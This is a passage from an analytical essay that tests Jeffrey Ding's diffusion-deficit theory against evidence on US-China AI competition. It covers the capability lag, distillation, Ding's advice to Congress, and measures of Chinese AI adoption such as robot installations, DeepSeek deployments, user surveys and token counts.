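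A lag of two to nine months fits most of these estimates, and none is close to two years. Still, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Ding's more cautious prediction to the senators was that America's lead in AI capabilities should endure. That prediction had held on this measure, though the lead was much smaller than he had led them to expect.

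### How China kept up with fewer chips

Ding and his co-authors were right that China would be short of computing power. In a Foreign Affairs essay, Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Kahl argues that this lets American firms train larger and more capable models.

The shortage held Chinese models back less than the three authors expected. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think that Chinese firms have concentrated on efficiency, while American ones pay for more computation to get the best performance. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also explains part of the result. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It found that Chinese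 organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models, which could weaken the effect of US limits on chip sales.

Distillation supports the comparison with a cyclist in the slipstream, because a laboratory that learns from American models can stay close behind them but would probably slow down if they stopped improving or their owners cut off access. Ding's theory assumes that rivals soon copy a general-purpose technology, so it is odd that he expected China to lag by years.

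This doesn't refute the diffusion deficit, which would have grown if China became better at building models and no better at using them. But the error weakens Ding's reassurance to Congress, because he told senators that China was behind at both. The two abilities can also affect each other. Cheap, capable Chinese models might remove the cost problem he saw for small businesses, while a chip shortage could make it hard to serve millions of users at once.

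### What Ding told Congress to do

Ding's first recommendation was to stay calm and avoid exaggerating China's abilities. He told the Commission that keeping existing policy is sometimes defensible, because even popular measures to support an industry can backfire. His second was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice from 1972 to 1995. He thought it could provide more balanced comparisons of the two countries and noted that the idea had support from both parties. His own figures had weaknesses that such an office might have caught, including old data and mixed-up years.

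His third recommendation was to fund AI adoption. He wanted more support for community colleges that train AI workers, along with technology centres and advisers to help small businesses use AI. He argued that this could matter at least as much as producing the very best experts. American firms would gain from wider AI skills however far behind China is, so the advice doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

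Ding's advice on regulation depends much more on the size of the gap. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was too far behind to surge ahead and that its developers already faced much stricter rules. They recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist. Ding told the senators that fears of China racing ahead because of US regulation "do not hold water".

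The first part of that reply is weaker now. A country with a lead of two or three years can adopt a safety rule that delays its laboratories by six months and still be ahead, but a country with a lead of four months could fall behind. Anyone who thinks the race is a sprint will find that risk hard to accept. The second part has held up, though not as the authors expected. They thought China's heavy regulation would hold its developers back, yet those developers stayed within months of the frontier despite censorship and rules that American companies didn't face. That is some evidence that well-designed American rules would slow developers less than Altman feared.

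## Is China now better than the United States at putting AI to use?

By late 2024 Ding accepted that Chinese laboratories had become strong competitors and that some of their models beat Western ones on certain tests. But in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, published that November, he argued that Chinese businesses were still making little use of these models. He cited a report by the Chinese technology news outlet Leiphone that many industrial companies did not really use large models. The models did badly on specialised industrial tasks, adapting them took expensive staff and computing power, and buyers had no reliable way to compare models.

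Most of the essay's other evidence concerns older technologies. Only 5 per cent of small and medium-sized Chinese firms used cloud hosting in 2013. By 2020, fewer than a tenth had started projects that used data-based predictions to improve their business. Ding partly blames the state. Internet censorship and rules on storing data inside China made it hard for small firms to use foreign cloud services, while large state-owned companies worried about handing their data to anyone else. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required AI developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is hardly possible with text scraped from the internet. Beijing later relaxed some of these rules.

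Skilled staff were also scarce. China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its labour ministry put the shortage at five million people. Many universities that offered the new AI degree lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

These figures are good evidence that adoption in China was low, but weaker evidence that it was lower than elsewhere. The Leiphone report was more than a year old by then, and companies in any country could have made the same complaints about large models. Ding concedes that the gap "is not unique to China". He cites a 2024 survey of six countries, not including China, in which only 7 per cent of Americans and 1 per cent of Japanese used ChatGPT every day.

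### The case that China leads

Some analysts now accept Ding's theory but reach the opposite conclusion about China. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that power depends on deploying AI at scale and that China may already be years ahead. Two Harvard researchers, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, make a more detailed case in an April 2026 working paper. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", according to *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The strategy gives priority to using AI in factories, logistics and other parts of the physical economy, where China already has scale.

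The main programme is the AI+ Initiative, which the government introduced in 2024 to build AI into existing industries. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says that a December 2025 plan from eight ministries set targets for individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles. Local governments then set their own targets based on the central ones. Money comes from more than 2,000 government guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies and have put trillions of yuan into sectors such as chips and robots.

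Chen and Rithmire's main example is UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker of humanoid robots. Liuzhou's city government invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its 1,000th that December.

That is very fast, but it shows how quickly China can make robots, and Ding's theory is about how widely a country uses them. The summary also praises UBTECH's 4,091 patent filings and its research spending, which averaged 62.4 per cent of revenue, but both measure innovation. A company that spends so much of its revenue on research probably doesn't sell much yet. Chen himself says that humanoid robots have not yet spread widely, because their hands are clumsy and models trained on text are poor at judging distance and movement. He thinks solving these problems could take five to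 ten years. If China then came to dominate humanoid robot exports, that would look more like a leading sector than like diffusion.

Chen and Rithmire also acknowledge that AI deployment is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. In a March 2025 interview on the Sinica podcast, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding summed up his book as a contest over which country can build the best channels between its Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities (he grew up in Iowa City). China's strategy hasn't yet met that standard, because it has mostly reached the country's two richest cities.

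Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution is more cautious in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee. He agrees that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about reaching artificial general intelligence, and he thinks that China's supply chains give it an advantage in producing robots. But he says that American start-ups and established companies are driving adoption at home, and that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in self-driving technology.

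Chan notes that Chinese open-weight models have become very popular abroad. Airbnb, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. This is a success for Alibaba, but by Ding's definition it counts towards American diffusion, because an American company is using the technology.

### Factories and robots

The evidence for China is strongest in manufacturing. Jonas Nahm, who studies industrial policy, described it in a February 2026 New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *AI factories*. China has built more than 30,000 "smart factories". At a plant owned by the appliance maker Midea, an AI system that coordinates the machines has cut response times from hours to seconds, according to a company official. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes far more cars per worker than its Californian one. The investor Weijian Shan puts the ratio at two to one in *Unraveling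 China's Productivity Paradox* (2025).

Nahm contrasts these plants with American manufacturers surveyed by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, an industry group. Only 18 per cent had a formal AI strategy for their operations, two-thirds were struggling to move AI from trials into production, and eight in ten were short of workers who could use AI tools. But this compares some of China's best factories with a broader group of American ones. A similar survey in China might well find many of the same problems.

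Nahm's most relevant evidence for Ding's theory is his description of shared digital networks, supported by the Chinese government, that let small manufacturers schedule work and monitor equipment without building their own systems. Ding's theory emphasizes this kind of channel for spreading technology. If a large share of small firms used the networks, that would be strong evidence against a diffusion deficit, but Nahm doesn't say how many do.

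In his 2024 essay, Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing a 2019 report from Alibaba's research institute. That evidence is now out of date. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the Federation's figure for China as 354,000, 59 per cent of the world total and 20 per cent more than the year before. The United States installed nearly 38,500, as Li Hanlin reported in Chinese for Xinhua (2026).

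China therefore installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, but it also has far more factory workers. The Federation accounts for this by measuring robot density, the number of robots in use per employee. By that measure the United States is still ahead of China, which has 166 robots per 10,000 workers, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). But Shan wrote in November 2025 that China's density was 50 per cent higher than America's. China's stock of robots didn't shrink, so the two figures probably come from very different counts of Chinese factory workers.

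China and the United States each installed about 30 new robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, assuming China has roughly 120 million such workers and the United States roughly 13 million. That rate is impressive for China, where lower wages mean factories save less by automating. It also counts against the idea that weak institutions keep new technology out of Chinese factories.

Robots are an imperfect guide to AI use, since many of them repeat fixed movements. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took about 72 per cent of China's new robots in 2025, but a general-purpose technology has to change offices, shops and hospitals too. Japan led the world in industrial robots in the 1980s but still fell behind the United States.

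### What happened after DeepSeek?

In early 2025 Chinese hospitals, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to announce that they were using DeepSeek's models. One Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed them by early March. Ding replied that summer in *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter that introduced another Leiphone report.

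Many of these organisations had bought an "all-in-one machine", a server that comes with DeepSeek already installed. Leiphone asked industry insiders about repeat orders and found only one leading vendor that had any, from a research institute that ordered two machines. A salesperson said enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten.

The report gives several reasons. Vendors often announced that a system was working before adapting it to the customer's needs. Large hospitals' machines sometimes couldn't serve enough people at once, and small hospitals had outdated computer systems. Ding adds that the first buyers, mainly state companies and local governments, wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek. They paid little attention to whether it would be worth the money.

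This is good evidence against taking the announcements at face value, and a reason for caution about AI+ as well. The programme aims for 70 per cent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to CNAS's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). Officials who have to meet such targets have a strong incentive to count unused servers as adoption.

However, sales of these machines are a poor measure of how much China uses DeepSeek. A private company can download the model for free or rent it through a cloud service, and some buyers may have stopped ordering machines because they found a cheaper way to run it. The report also covers only the first few months, when Ding's theory predicts slow and clumsy adoption in any country. The American manufacturers who couldn't get beyond trials had much the same trouble.

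### Counting users, firms and tokens

China looks strong in counts of individual users. An official survey by the China Internet Network Information Center found 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Georgetown Law's *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* cites an early 2026 Microsoft estimate that 31.3 per cent of working-age people in the United States used generative AI, which ranked the country 21st out of 147.

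These two percentages aren't comparable. The Chinese one would be higher if the survey had counted only people of working age. The Chinese survey also relies on asking people what they use, while Microsoft estimates use from data on its own products, with adjustments for each country. Microsoft's estimates for China have been well below those for the United States, though its data probably leave out many people who use only Chinese apps. So either country can come out ahead, depending on the source.

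Even a perfect count of users would be a poor measure of diffusion in Ding's sense, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who uses AI to reorganise a production line.

Figures on firms ought to be more useful, but the best-known comparison is unreliable. In ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, Ding translated a Chinese article that put AI adoption at 78 per cent of American companies and at most 15 per cent of Chinese ones. He traced the American figure to McKinsey, a consultancy, but couldn't confirm the Chinese one. McKinsey's figure comes from a worldwide survey, not an American one, and includes any organisation that uses AI in at least one part of its business.

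The US Census Bureau asks a much broader sample of American businesses, most of them small, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the summer of 2025 just under 10 per cent said yes, about an eighth of McKinsey's figure, though the share has risen since. Survey results depend heavily on which firms are covered and what counts as use. Neither Ding nor his critics cite a Chinese survey of the same kind, so their evidence can't establish which country has the larger share of firms using AI.

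Ding himself has become sceptical of such surveys. In a mid-2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he said that a finding that 90 per cent of businesses are "using AI" is close to meaningless, because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would rather look at job advertisements for machine-learning engineers. He also suggests counting tokens, the pieces of text or other data that a model reads and produces, as a rough measure of how much organisations use AI.

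Token counts can mislead too. Asia Society notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. Developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. Its ranking doesn't measure how much Chinese businesses use AI, because the developers could be anywhere. The ranking also leaves out what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. And an AI agent can use millions of tokens on a task and still fail.

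### Will Chinese companies pay for AI?

Spending is a better sign of serious use, since few companies keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them. The article Ding translated puts the capital spending of four American technology giants at 5.36 trillion yuan over five years, against 630 billion for seven Chinese internet companies. The Chinese figure omits ByteDance, TikTok's owner, so the gap looks larger than it is. American data centres also serve customers worldwide, so some of that spending reflects demand from abroad.

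Ding told UBS that Chinese laboratories invest less because they lack the best chips and have less money, but perhaps most of all because Chinese companies are less willing to pay for large language models. In ChinAI he links this reluctance partly to the software piracy of the 2000s. Companies that spend little can still use AI heavily, though, because many of the best Chinese models are free to download. American offices and service firms are probably still ahead in using AI, given the country's lead in cloud computing and digital records, but nobody has measured the gap.

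Weak demand is also a problem for the strategy Chen and Rithmire describe. They warn that AI could reinforce a pattern seen in solar panels and electric cars, in which China builds enormous capacity, prices fall at home and companies export the surplus. Chinese factories could become much more productive this way, but trading partners might block the exports, and firms in a price war would have little money for retraining staff or reorganising their work.

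Analysts disagree about whether fear of unemployment will slow AI adoption. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects that Beijing's concern for stability will slow it. It describes a 2025 case in which a court ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI had replaced him. The company first had to try renegotiating his contract, retraining him or moving him to another job. Chen thinks local officials feel less pressure because many factory workers are migrants without local residency rights, and officials have no formal political responsibility for them. Both could be right about different groups, since Chen expects AI to threaten office jobs more than manual trades, and unemployment among young graduates is already high.

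### Is the United States damaging its own lead?

Ding still expects the United States to win in the long run. He told UBS that the country has a "much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China came out ahead. But in early 2026, in the interview reposted as *China vs. USA*, he said that the Trump administration had hurt the country's long-run ability to spread AI much more than it had helped. The administration's AI action plan recognises slow adoption as a bottleneck, but Ding compared this to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out".

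He is most worried about restrictions on international students and reduced support for universities and community colleges. This follows from the role of foreign engineers in his account of the contest with Japan. Nahm also criticizes trade policy. American manufacturers often automate with imported robots and sensors, and the administration has opened a national security investigation that could lead to tariffs on this equipment.

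These policies matter because Ding is comparing China with the United States. Even if he is right about every weakness in Chinese adoption, China could overtake the United States if American adoption slowed enough. His confidence depends on how large the American lead was before these policies, and his main figures for it date from 2017 to 2021. He also hasn't estimated how much the new policies will shrink that lead. Today's adoption figures can't show whether he is right about the damage, because a student whom the United States turns away in 2026 might not have started work as an engineer until 2030.
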